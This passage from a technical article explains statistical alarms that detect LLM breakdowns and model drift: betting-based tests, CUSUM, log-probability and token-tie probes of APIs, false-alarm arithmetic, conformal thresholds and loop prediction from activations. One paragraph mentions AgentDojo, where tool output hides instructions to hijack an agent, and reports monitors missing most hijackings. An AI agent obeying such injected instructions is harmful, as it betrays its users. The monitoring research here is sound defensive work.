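Suppose μ₀ = 0.3, λ = 0.5, and the starting money is 1 unit. A loop with a score of 0.9 multiplies the money by 1.3 at each step, so the money passes the alarm threshold of 20 at the twelfth step. But a healthy score of 0.2 multiplies it by 0.95, so only 0.006 units are left after 100 healthy steps. A loop that starts then needs 31 steps to set off the alarm.

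There are several ways to avoid this delay, and each changes the guarantee:

- Ettifouri and colleagues take the logarithm of the money and stop it from falling below zero, as in CUSUM. The loop then needs 12 steps whenever it starts. But the program in effect gets its losses back for free, so Ville's inequality no longer applies.
- Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, describe e-detectors, which start a new bet with a fresh unit at every step and add up the results. These guarantee an average time between false alarms. With a limit of 1,000, a healthy stream runs for at least 1,000 steps on average before the alarm sounds.
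- Farran divides the original unit among all possible starting times, which preserves the 5% guarantee for the monitor's whole life. Late bets get very little money, though. With the bets in the example, a loop that began at step 1,000 could take up to 65 steps to detect.

For a service that runs for years, a guaranteed average time between false alarms is probably more useful than a lifetime limit. Engineers can tolerate an occasional false alarm if they know roughly how often to expect one.

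All of these guarantees depend on an assumption that text tends to break. Ville's inequality requires that

E[a_n | everything before step n] ≤ μ₀

at every step of a healthy stream. It is not enough for healthy scores to be low on average. They must be low on average even when the program knows the preceding text. A repetition score usually isn't, because one high value makes the next one likely to be high as well. If a correct table keeps the score at 0.8, then with μ₀ = 0.41 and λ = 0.5 the money grows by 19.5% per token, and 17 tokens are enough to pass 20. Ettifouri and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of about 20% for a nominal 5%, though the floor in their detector may have contributed to that as well as the dependence.

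The assumption is easier to meet across a whole service. The program can compute one score per conversation and sample conversations at random, so that one user's long session of tables doesn't dominate the stream. Scores from different users may still rise and fall together over the day, in which case the baseline has to account for that daily pattern.

A betting program can also change what it bets on, as long as it chooses each bet before it sees the next response. This would have helped in the goblin case. If "goblin" seems common in one batch, the program can bet on that word in the next batch, and the guarantee still holds even though nobody listed the word in advance. Zhou and colleagues tested a more elaborate version on restaurant reviews, in which the share that mentioned a restaurant's ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. A language model read the incoming reviews and proposed yes-or-no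 questions to bet on. It soon proposed one about ambiance, and this monitor detected the change faster than those with a fixed target. Calling a language model for each check takes too much compute for a lightweight alarm, but a program could bet on word counts in the same way with little compute.

### Fixed test prompts

Both operators and customers can also check whether a model has changed by sending it the same prompt repeatedly. Many customers use models through an API, which lets their software send prompts to a provider's servers, and the provider may change the model or the servers without telling them.

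Repeating a whole benchmark is an expensive way to do this. One project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day and shut down after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, reduced the test to almost nothing. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token of output, and record the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These numbers vary a little between identical requests, because servers process requests in changing batches and on different chips. The method therefore repeats the request and compares averages:

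S = (1/m) Σ_i |ā_i − b̄_i|

Here ā_i and b̄_i are the average log-probabilities of token i in the earlier and later samples, and m is the number of different tokens that appeared. If two tokens averaged −0.50 and −1.20 before, and −0.55 and −1.10 after, S is 0.075.

To test whether S is large, the program combines the samples from both periods, splits them at random into two groups and recomputes S, repeating this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give an S at least as large as the original, the program reports a change. This procedure, called a permutation test, requires no assumption about how the noise is distributed.

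The researchers made 290 altered versions of five small open models and took ten samples from each side for every test. S distinguished altered models from unaltered ones with an AUC of 0.915 overall. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights once on one example, and the removal of about 0.1% of the weights. Hourly monitoring of one model would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. A test built on 100 algebra questions had an AUC of 0.878 and would cost $332.

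The main limitation is access to log-probabilities, which only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter returned. OpenRouter is a gateway to many providers, and an endpoint is a particular model at a particular provider. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces B3IT, a method that needs only the output tokens. It uses prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens have almost exactly the same probability.

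The softmax formula shows why a tie in token scores is so sensitive to small changes in the model. Suppose two tokens have equal scores and a change to the model raises one of them by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, which would take a huge number of samples to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, the difference becomes 0.01/0.001 = 10, and the probability rises to 99.995%. If the two scores had been far apart, the model would have given the same token before and after, and the change would not have been detected.

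The program finds such prompts by sending many very short inputs three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that get more than one answer. It found at least one on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. It then samples each chosen prompt 50 times as a reference, and three times at each later check. When two tokens are equally likely, three samples will all be the same token a quarter of the time, so one prompt would give many false alarms. With five prompts, the chance of this happening on all of them is about one in a thousand.

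B3IT detected altered versions of nine open models with an AUC of 0.90, at a cost of $2.20 a year. For a single step of fine-tuning, its AUC was 0.87. The best earlier method that used only output tokens cost $67 a year to reach an AUC of 0.88.

Both methods also found apparent changes in commercial services:

| | Log-probability tracking | B3IT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the program reads | Log-probabilities of one token | The first token or word of the output |
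| Endpoints monitored | 189 | 53 |
| Time and frequency | Over four months, hourly | 23 days, daily |
| Suspected changes | 37 | 8 |

Most of these cases remain unconfirmed. Two providers told the researchers they couldn't share details, and two others did not reply. One of the eight B3IT cases is certain, because Together AI's public changelog records that the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one.

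A probe that reads only the first token can miss the faults that matter most for a breakdown alarm. Loops usually develop late in an answer, and a change that makes a model stop too early or too late may not affect the first token. Such a probe can also miss a fault that affects only a few servers. When Anthropic's routing fault began, at 0.8% of requests, an hourly probe would have reached a misconfigured server about once every five days, and averaging would have hidden that one odd sample. The operator can avoid this by probing each server separately, but a customer can't choose the server.

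### When the users change

Statistics on live traffic cover the whole answer and every server, so they can detect the faults that a fixed probe misses. But a change in the prompts, the users or the documents a system retrieves can move the same statistics, as can an update to the model. Xie lists all four among the things that can shift after a launch.

Suppose answers with code have an average repetition score of 0.4 and other answers have 0.1. If the share of coding requests rises from 20% to 50%, the overall average rises from 0.16 to 0.25. A CUSUM with an allowance of 0.2 would eventually raise an alarm, even though the model has not changed.

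A change in what users request can also hide a fault. Suppose coding requests fall from 50% to 20% while a bug raises the repetition score of every kind of answer by 0.05. The overall average falls from 0.25 to 0.21, so the service seems to have improved even though every kind of answer has become worse. Tracking the score separately for code and other answers would reveal the bug and prevent the false alarm in the first example.

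Leong's experiments are a clear example of this confusion, because the monitor raised alarms when the prompts had changed but the classifiers had not. The study was meant to detect changes in the prompts, but an engineer who saw only the alarm might have looked for a bug in the classifier. When Leong replaced the uniform test prompts with a mixture of harmless prompts that included code, creative writing and long conversations, the KS monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the alarm limit using the mixed prompts lowered the rate to 2.6%.

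Sending fixed prompts to each server can help separate a change in the users from a change in the model or its software, since users can't affect those prompts. If the statistics change on live traffic but not on the fixed prompts, the users are the more likely cause. If they change on both, the model or its software has probably changed. The fixed prompts have to go through the same system as the users' requests, though. In 2025, three modified system prompts (the standing instructions that a product adds to each conversation) changed how Grok behaved on X. Fixed prompts sent directly to the model would not have included those instructions, so their statistics would not have shown the change.

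### Changes that do no harm

A monitor can correctly detect a change that is unimportant. One of the 37 changes that log-probability tracking found left the probabilities the same and altered only the text attached to them. The researchers think this was a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens. Log-probability tracking also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. Farran's monitor raises an alarm whether a model's stated probabilities become more or less accurate, so someone has to inspect the data to find out which happened.

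*CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) notes that a statistically valid detector can miss errors of meaning. Ville's inequality limits how often the alarm sounds when the scores haven't changed, but it doesn't establish whether a change in the scores means the answers have gotten worse.

The choice of statistic matters more. Average log-probability changes with almost any alteration to the model, so an alarm based on it is weak evidence of a change in quality. The rate of verbatim loops would barely change after one step of fine-tuning, but if it doubles while the mix of requests stays the same, users are almost certainly getting worse answers. An operator can use average log-probability to decide when to run a quality test that needs more compute, and the loop rate to decide when to page an engineer.

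Zhou and colleagues monitored clinical notes drafted by an AI system at the University of California, San Francisco, together with the doctors' edits, before and after a known update to the model. After the update, doctors restructured the drafts less often and deleted less unnecessary text. These measurements alone could not show whether the drafts were better or the doctors had begun to trust the system too much and had stopped checking. Many of the rheumatologists who used the system reported that the notes were better organized and more precise about medication, so at least part of the change was an improvement.

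## False alarms

To set the limit on an alarm, an operator has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable, and the answer depends on what counts as one case. Three rates are easy to confuse:

- The rate per check is the chance that a single check of healthy output triggers the alarm.
- The rate per response is the chance that at least one check triggers it during a healthy response.
- The rate per unit of time is how often a whole service gets a false alarm. Statisticians usually express it as the average run length, the average number of checks before a false alarm.

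If a healthy response goes through n independent checks, each with a false-positive rate of p, the rate for the whole response is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each check has a 0.1% false alarm rate and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a response checked 200 times is 1 − 0.999^200, or 18%. A service that sends 10,000 such responses a day would get false alarms on about 1,800 of them, an average of one affected response every 48 seconds.

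Checks on the same text are rarely independent. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that the false alarm rate per response can then lie anywhere between p and np, or 0.1% to 20% in this example. It is lowest when the same few responses trigger every check, and highest when each check goes off on different responses. The operator therefore has to measure the rate on whole responses. A simple way is to record the highest score in each healthy response and set the limit so that very few of these maximums exceed it.

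For an agent, the false alarm rate that matters may be the rate per task, counting all retries. If each attempt has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the agent makes ten independent attempts, the task has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

An alarm on overall traffic needs a false alarm rate per unit of time. An hourly check with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm gives one about every 1,000 hours, or six weeks. If the operator keeps 50 separate counts for different products, servers and model versions, and checks each of them hourly, a false alarm comes about every 20 hours. "Average run length" can mean the average time between false alarms, which should be long, or the time a detector needs to catch a real failure, which should be short. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses the second meaning.

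### Rare failures

Suppose one response in 2,000 breaks down and the alarm catches 90% of these. A million responses then include 500 broken ones, and the alarm catches 450. Its precision depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate per response | False alarms | Correct alarms | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9,995 | 450 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 450 | 31% |
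| 0.01% | 100 | 450 | 82% |

Better recall would hardly improve precision. An alarm that caught all 500 broken responses with a false-positive rate of 1% would still have a precision of 5%. Precision also falls when the model improves. If breakdowns became a tenth as common, the alarm in the last row would go off correctly 45 times and falsely 100 times, a precision of 31%.

A precision figure from a study applies only to traffic with a similar share of failures. The loop detector of Lazaridis and colleagues reached a precision of 0.88 on a sample in which 44 of the 81 outputs were repetitive. Four of its five false alarms occurred because the detector stripped the formatting from lines that contained nothing else, which left them all empty and therefore identical. The fifth came from a long row of separator characters. A stricter detector, Antidoom, raised one false alarm on the same outputs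 but missed 18 of the 44 repetitive ones.

To show that a false-positive rate is very low, an operator needs many healthy responses. Suppose the limit is the highest score among m of them. The operator can be 95% confident that the true rate is at most α if

(1 − α)^m ≤ 0.05

For a rate of 5%, m is 59, as Gao calculates. For 1% it is 299, and for 0.01% it is about 30,000.

A large service can collect 30,000 responses in minutes, but if one response in 2,000 breaks down, about 15 of them will be broken. If one of these is a long loop, it will probably have the highest score, and a limit set at that score would let almost every later loop through. Before setting the limit, someone has to read the highest-scoring responses, but not all 30,000, and remove the broken ones.

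Measuring an alarm's false-positive rate also requires a definition of "healthy" output. *Right On Q* (2026), a study of reasoning in compressed models, provides detailed criteria for its labelers. A response is looping if one unit of text repeats about eight times in a row, or if the repetition runs for about 1,000 characters, even if a number changes each time. A table that covers distinct cases and then stops is healthy, but a list that counts upward without end is a loop. Repeating the same derivation in new words doesn't count as a loop, however unproductive it is. An operator who wants to catch that failure needs a different label, and would measure a different false-positive rate for the same alarm.

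### Logging, retrying and halting

The right limit depends on what the software does when the alarm sounds. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a rule for deciding whether to intervene in an agent's work. Let p be the share of tasks that would fail without intervention, r the share of those that intervening rescues, and d the share of successful tasks that it spoils. The success rate changes by

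p · r − (1 − p) · d

which is positive only if p > d / (r + d).

One test used a critic, a small model trained to predict whether an agent's run would fail. The critic predicted failure well, with an overall AUC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action or sent the agent a warning. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, this cut the success rate of the model MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to between 35% and 39%, because the interruptions derailed runs that would have succeeded.

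Intervening helped when nearly every run was going to fail. In a pilot test of 50 simulated household tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed about 89% of the time. Intervention rescued 12% of the failing runs and spoiled 56% of the successful ones, so it would help overall only if the failure rate was above 82%. The pilot's failure rate was above that threshold, which implied a small gain. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best version raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

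The same rule applies to single alarms if p is the precision, r the chance that the action repairs a broken response, and d the chance that it spoils a healthy one. Suppose a retry repairs 80% of broken responses and spoils 5% of healthy ones. The precision must then exceed 0.05/0.85, or about 6%. In the table above, retrying would repair 360 responses at either false-positive rate, but it would spoil 500 at a rate of 1% and 50 at 0.1%.

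Halting a long task needs a much stricter limit. Suppose that stopping a broken agent saves an hour of computing, and that stopping a healthy one destroys ten hours of work. Halting is then worthwhile only if the precision is above 10/11, or 91%, and even a false-positive rate of 0.01% is too high to achieve that. If the software instead pauses the task and saves its state, a false alarm wastes only the time someone needs to restart it, so the operator can accept a lower precision.

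Logging a false alarm can't harm the answer, so the limit can be low unless someone has to read the log. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a million responses produce 10,445 entries, which would take about 350 hours to read at two minutes each.

An operator can also let the alarm trigger a second check that uses more compute. If each check flags 1% of healthy responses and their errors are independent, only 0.01% set off both. But a long table that sets off one repetition count will probably set off another, so the second check should use different evidence, such as whether the user asked for a table.

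### The school math experiment

Ettifouri and colleagues tested their alarm on real output as well as the synthetic streams. They ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, on the first 100 test problems of GSM8K. They ran it both at its normal 16-bit precision and compressed to 4 bits, with a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer.

The first baseline for the alarm score was 0.15, but healthy answers averaged 0.23. Evidence therefore built up even when nothing was wrong, and the alarm went off on 93% to 95% of all answers. Its precision was no better than picking answers at random.

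They then raised the baseline to 0.41, the 90th percentile of scores in healthy answers, and reran the detector on saved answers, about 38% of which were bad. For the 4-bit model, precision rose to 0.61 and recall was 0.46, or about 17 correct alarms and 11 false ones. For the 16-bit model, precision was 0.57 and recall was 0.56. The false-positive rate was still about 20%.

Such an alarm would be of little use on a service where failures are rare. If one answer in 2,000 were bad, a recall of 0.46 and a false-positive rate of 20% would mean that only about one alarm in 870 was correct. Real performance could be somewhat worse, because the calibration and test answers were not strictly separate.

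The experiment also tested whether acting on the alarm improves the answers. When the alarm sounded, the software deleted the most recent tokens, changed the sampling settings and let the model continue. After repeated alarms, it also inserted a one-sentence instruction to recheck the previous step.

| | 16-bit model | 4-bit model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy without and with intervention | 68%, 72% | 63%, 69% |
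| Wrong answers fixed | 11 | 10 |
| Right answers broken | 7 | 4 |
| p-value | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Average tokens without and with intervention | 1,174, 1,510 | 997, 1,282 |
| Answers that hit the length limit, without and with intervention | 28%, 31% | 22%, 19% |

These gains are inconclusive. For the 4-bit model, the outcome changed on 14 problems, 10 of them for the better. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least this uneven would happen 18% of the time. The intervention also used 28% more tokens, and the researchers had not yet compared it with other uses of the extra tokens, such as generating several answers and taking the most common one.

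Ettifouri and colleagues attribute the broken answers to indiscriminate intervention. That suggests the accuracy figures come from the version that interrupted nearly everything. If so, nobody has yet measured whether the calibrated alarm improves accuracy.

### Testing again after every score

Many companies use a strong language model as a judge to score their product's answers, and they investigate when the average score falls. The judge can change too, if its provider updates it. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) compared three ways to detect such a change.

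Li took 200 answers that people had already rated and had the current judge score one of them again after every fifth item in a stream of 1,200. Since the answers and the human ratings stayed the same, a lasting change in the gap between judge and humans had to come from the judge. In some streams nothing changed. In others, at item 300, Li replaced the judge with a more lenient model or gave it a stricter prompt. There were 60 streams for each condition, and Li repeated the whole test on a second dataset. In the table, the first number in each pair is for chatbot answers and the second for summaries:

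| Detector | False alarms on stable streams | Detected lenient judge | Detected strict prompt | Median delay for strict prompt, in items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rolling z-test | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% | 73%, 83% | 138, 72 |
| Calibrated Page-Hinkley | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% | 65%, 100% | 530, 248 |
| E-process | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% | 97%, 100% | 370, 205 |

The rolling z-test, which Li describes as the industry default, compares the average of the latest scores with the baseline and raises an alarm if a difference that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. It repeats this after every new score, up to 240 times in a stream. A false alarm would be almost certain if the tests were independent, but they share most of their data, so the actual rate was 75%, about what 27 independent tests would give.

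The z-test was also the fastest detector, but its speed is misleading. On the chatbot answers, it raised an alarm in all 60 streams with a change, before the change in 16 and after it in 44. It also raised an alarm in three-quarters of the streams without a change, so its alarm is very weak evidence that the judge has changed.

Page-Hinkley kept false alarms low after Li calibrated it on 60 stable streams, but it missed most of the changes to a more lenient judge. The calibration is valid only for streams of the same length, and longer streams would give more false alarms. The e-process needs no such calibration, and its guarantee should hold here because the program draws the rated answers at random. Repetition scores within a single response, however, depend on one another, so the result is better evidence for monitoring a service with fixed prompts than for monitoring one answer as it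 appears.

An alarm can also detect a real change but misidentify its source. Li ran a second monitor on the product's own scores and artificially made the judge harsher. With 50 rated answers and a check every 20 items, the system wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 streams. With 200 rated answers and a check every five items, it never did so on the chatbot data. An operator who uses a judge to decide which responses are healthy has a similar problem, because updating the judge can change the measured false-positive rate even when the alarm stays the same.

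### Thresholds with a guarantee

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, set the threshold directly on the rate per response. A separate model, the verifier, scores the text after every step, and the alarm sounds the first time the score falls below a threshold λ. To choose λ, the operator needs n healthy responses from the same kind of traffic. The method, called conformal risk control (CRC), takes the highest λ for which

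(n / (n + 1)) · R(λ) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ ε

Here R(λ) is the share of the n responses on which the alarm would sound at any point, and ε is the highest acceptable false-positive rate. With 99 healthy responses and ε = 5%, the alarm may sound on at most four of them. The added 1/(n + 1) allows for the chance that the next response scores lower than any in the sample.

This keeps the false-positive rate at or below 5% on average over all the samples the operator might have drawn, but an unlucky sample can still give a higher rate. A stricter version, UCB (upper confidence bound), keeps the rate below the limit for all but a small share of samples, though its recall is lower. With 100 healthy cases, a limit of 5% and 95% confidence, Gao's version of the stricter rule allows only one case to exceed the threshold.

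E-valuator, the method of Sadhuka and colleagues, uses the whole history of the verifier's scores. After each step t it estimates

M_t = p₀(s_1, …, s_t) / p₁(s_1, …, s_t)

where p₀ is the probability of that sequence of scores in runs that fail and p₁ its probability in runs that succeed. If a sequence is six times as likely in failing runs, M is 6. With exact probabilities, Ville's inequality would allow a threshold of 1/α for a false-positive rate of α. Sadhuka and colleagues have to estimate the probabilities from a few hundred runs, so their preferred version records the highest M in each successful run and sets the threshold from those values.

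Schirmer and colleagues compared the two approaches on math problems and harmful conversations. DeepLearning.AI's summary, *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, gives approximate figures for CRC and E-valuator at an allowed false-positive rate of 20%:

| Test | Failures caught by CRC | Failures caught by E-valuator | Progress at alarm, CRC | Progress at alarm, E-valuator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
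| Math, Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| Math, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| Harmful replies (FineHarm) | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Conversations with people trying to provoke harm | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

On the first three tests, the simple threshold did about as well as E-valuator. On the last, it caught far fewer failures but raised the alarm much earlier on average. Part of that lead may be an artifact, since each method's average covers only the failures it caught. If the obvious failures are also the early ones, a method that catches few others will have an early average.

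Sadhuka and colleagues got the opposite result in their tests. On HotpotQA, with an allowed false-positive rate of 40%, E-valuator caught 78% of failing runs and a simple calibrated threshold caught 36%. But the simple threshold's actual false-positive rate was only 12%, far below the limit. The verifier was a language model that wrote its probability as text. If the verifier mostly used a few round numbers, the threshold could move only in large jumps, which might explain the gap. On math problems, where the verifier gave finer scores, E-valuator was still ahead, raising alarms after 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8. The evidence doesn't clearly favor either method, and an operator could reasonably start with the simple threshold.

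The two math rows also show the effect of the base rate. Mistral-7B got 74% of the problems wrong and Claude Haiku 4.5 got 10% wrong. If the false-positive rate was the full 20%, about 92% of CRC's alarms on Mistral were correct, but only about 29% of its alarms on Claude were.

A guaranteed false-positive rate doesn't make the signal better at finding failures. Schirmer and colleagues replaced the verifier with the lowest token log-probability in each step, which takes almost no compute to record. At an allowed false-positive rate of about 30%, the share of wrong Mistral solutions they caught fell from over 90% to around 50%. The test measured detection of wrong answers, not breakdowns, so it doesn't show how well log-probabilities would detect word salad.

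The guarantee also depends on the calibration data resembling the live traffic. Gao tested monitors on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text returned by a tool contains hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent. Thresholds set on 100 healthy cases should have kept the false-positive rate below 10%, but on new tasks it was between 18.7% and 20%. If the old and new tasks had come from the same distribution, the probability of a rate that high would have been about 0.2%. At the stricter 5% setting, the monitors caught at most two of 38 hijackings. One that caught none had an AUC of 0.92 on single attempts, so a high AUC does not guarantee that an alarm works at a low false-positive rate.

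### One baseline for everyone

The false-positive rate can be acceptable overall but high for one group of users. Suppose an alarm goes off on 100 of 100,000 healthy responses, and all 100 are among the 10,000 that contain code or tables. The overall rate is 0.1%, but the rate for responses with code or tables is 1%. A programmer who gets 50 such responses a day has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm each day, while someone who only uses the model to write letters gets none.

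Gao saw this kind of concentration in AgentDojo. At the 5% setting, a monitor that used the visible text raised two false alarms in 75 healthy cases, a rate of 2.7%. Both were among the 14 cases set in a simulated Slack workspace, where the rate was 14.3%. Two false alarms are too few to estimate the rate for Slack, but the average doesn't describe every type of task.

Programming languages can differ in the same way. *From Tokens to Files* (2026) tests a detector of AI-written code on real files from before 2022, with one threshold for all languages. The threshold was the 99th percentile of the scores on development data, which should give a false-positive rate of about 1%. The rate for Dart, the worst case, was 4.3%. The gap can be far larger with human languages. QwQ-32B-Preview rarely mixed languages in its reasoning when the prompt was in English, so a foreign-script alarm on that reasoning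 would have interrupted almost only people who wrote in Chinese.

Raising the common limit reduces false alarms for people who ask for code, but it misses more breakdowns in prose. Suppose again that healthy code has a repetition score of about 0.4 and healthy prose about 0.1. Most code stays below a limit of 0.7, but so does a prose answer stuck at 0.6, six times the normal score for prose. The false alarms that remain still affect people who ask for code.

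Differences in task difficulty have a similar effect on alarms for agents. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had attempted the same tasks several times. In one example, an agent solved one programming task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that ignores the run and scores each attempt by its task's failure rate has an AUC of 0.90 across the 20 attempts. Within either task its AUC is 0.50, because every attempt gets the same score.

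Across a whole benchmark, a predictor that did not watch the run reached an AUC of 0.945. Monitors that did watch it had an AUC of only 0.50 to 0.55 when they compared runs of the same task at an early stage, and the researchers estimate that stopping runs early is worthwhile only at about 0.84 to 0.93. An alarm with one baseline for all tasks may therefore mostly detect hard tasks. It would then interrupt users with the hardest problems, even in runs that were about to succeed.

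Separate baselines reduce these errors and can also reveal faults that an average hides. In one of Li's tests, quality fell slightly in a single topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the drop at any of three sampling budgets, but separate monitors for each topic could detect it.

Separate baselines need more data and more time. Li's monitor tracked five quality criteria in six topics, so it made 30 separate bets. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 10%, each bet had to reach 300 units of imaginary money, instead of the 10 that a single bet would have needed. If the money grows by 30% at each step, reaching 300 takes 22 steps and reaching 10 takes 9. The data requirement is even harder to meet, because proving a false-positive rate of 0.01% takes about 30,000 healthy responses in each group. For a language that makes up 1% of the traffic, the service has to send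 about three million responses to collect that many.

A few broad groups, such as prose, code, tables and long strings of digits, are probably enough to start with, along with separate baselines for the most common languages. Gao's rule is to set no threshold for a group with too little data. One of Gao's tests had only 23 healthy cases for calibration, too few for a limit of 5% or even 10%, so the monitor raised no alarms, and both its false-positive rate and its recall were zero. An operator could still log the scores for such a group and start to act on them once there are enough healthy examples.

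## Whether the alarm comes early enough

An alarm can come early for one event and late for another. If the event happens at token t_event and the alarm sounds at token t_alarm, then

lead time = t_event − t_alarm

and a negative value means that the alarm came too late. Three events matter for a breakdown alarm: the onset of the failure, the moment a user sees the bad text, and an action that nobody can undo, such as a payment.

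Suppose an agent is writing an email to a supplier. At token 2,000 it begins to repeat a 30-token sentence, and the alarm sounds when the fifth copy is complete, at token 2,120. The software shows the draft to a user as it is written, but holds back the latest 100 tokens. At token 3,000 the draft reaches its length limit and the software sends it.

| Event | Token | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
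| The first repeat begins | 2,000 | −120 |
| The user sees the first repeat | 2,100 | −20 |
| The software sends the email | 3,000 | +880 |

At 50 tokens per second, 880 tokens take about 18 seconds, which is plenty of time for a program to cancel the email. If the software held back 200 tokens, the alarm would also come before the user saw the loop, but every reply would appear two seconds later than before.

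An operator can increase the alarm's lead time by having the software hold each of the agent's actions, such as a payment or email, until it has checked all the text that led up to the action. This works only if that text already contains evidence of the breakdown.

For a long agent run, it makes more sense to measure the delay in messages. In Vending-Bench, o3-mini wrote about 1,300 nearly identical messages before its run ended. Stopping the run at an alarm after the tenth would have been too late to catch the onset, but would still have avoided almost all of the repetition.

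### Predicting a loop from inside the model

Duan and colleagues tried to sound the alarm before the first repeat. A loop of sentences usually follows a stretch in which the model goes in circles while the wording still varies, and they looked for signs of this in the model's internal activations. Their detector works as follows:

1. After each sentence, the program averages the activations of the model's last layer over the sentence. The result is a list of numbers, h.
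2. A linear classifier that has learned to tell loops from normal reasoning turns h into a score, x = w·h + b. A positive score means that the sentence resembles part of a loop.
3. A CUSUM adds up the scores into a sum, S, with the average score in healthy answers as its allowance.
4. The alarm sounds when S stays above a limit for three to five sentences in a row, depending on the model. The limit is 1.2 to 1.5 times the highest S in a set of healthy answers.

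The researchers calibrated the detector on 50 healthy answers from each model, then tested it on at least 50 looping and 50 healthy ones. The models produced all the answers by greedy decoding on LoopBench problems. A detection counts as early if the alarm sounds before the first repeat, and the average warning is calculated from early detections only.

| Model | Early detection rate | False-positive rate | Warning in sentences | Warning in tokens |
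| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.74 | 0.24 | 44 | 1,664 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 46 | 1,872 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.76 | 0.28 | 49 | 1,865 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.72 | 0.30 | 37 | 1,306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.64 | 0.30 | 45 | 1,815 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.76 | 0.32 | 51 | 1,751 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.74 | 0.28 | 41 | 1,421 |
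| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 0.72 | 0.26 | 42 | 1,456 |

For Phi-4-reasoning, the 1,421-token warning would last about 28 seconds at 50 tokens per second. Without the rule that S must stay high for several sentences, the false-positive rate for this model would have been 62%. The rule reduced early detection by 10 percentage points and shortened the warning by about 215 tokens.

Even with the rule, this detector raises far too many false alarms for ordinary traffic. For Phi-4-reasoning, about 57% of alarms would be correct if a third of the answers looped, but only about one in 760 would be correct if one answer in 2,000 looped. Some of the early detections may also be luck, because a detector that goes off in 28% of healthy answers will probably go off before some loops by chance.

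The false-positive rates are oddly high for a limit above every score in the calibration set. If the calibration and test answers had been alike, then with 95% confidence, fewer than 6% of the healthy test answers should have crossed it. The two sets probably differed, and a deployed detector would have the same problem whenever its traffic changed.

Recognizing a loop that has already started is much easier than predicting which of the answers that go in circles will end in one. The same type of classifier distinguished looping sentences from normal ones with at least 98% accuracy in every model tested.

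Duan and colleagues did not try to predict numerical loops, because long calculations often have to repeat digits. Their detector is also a probe that needs the model's activations, so a customer who receives only text can't use it.

### What the text alone can give

Token probabilities don't provide the same warning. In the traces that Duan and colleagues plotted, entropy fluctuated normally until the loop began and then dropped almost to zero. An alarm for low entropy can therefore sound no earlier than the start of the loop, and it sounds a few tokens later if it waits for several low values in a row.

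The only sign a reader could see before a loop was that words such as "But" and "Wait" became more frequent. This increase is an average, so it doesn't establish how many individual loops a word count would predict.

A repetition count always comes after the onset. If a block of L tokens repeats and the detector waits for k copies, the alarm sounds (k − 1) · L tokens after the first repeat begins:

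| Length of the block | 3 copies | 5 copies | 20 copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 tokens | 60 | 120 | 570 |
| 150 tokens | 300 | 600 | 2,850 |

This delay may not matter much. In a second experiment, Duan and colleagues interrupted looping answers with the instruction "Conclude now and provide the answer." They interrupted either after a sentence had repeated three times, which a program can detect from the text, or when the internal detector raised an alarm. They then counted how many answers finished their reasoning within 4,000 tokens.

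Averaged over the eight models, 71% of loops ended in a finished answer after the late interruption and 76% after the early one. With 50 loops per model, that is about 19 more finished answers out of 400. Each model gained between 2 and 8 percentage points. The paper describes the decoding as greedy in one place and as ordinary sampling in another, so it is unclear which produced these figures. Finishing means only that the model stopped reasoning, and its answer could still be wrong.

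The early detector would also have gone off in a quarter to a third of healthy answers and prompted the model to conclude, so the later alarm is better for most services.

### Why a late stop still pays

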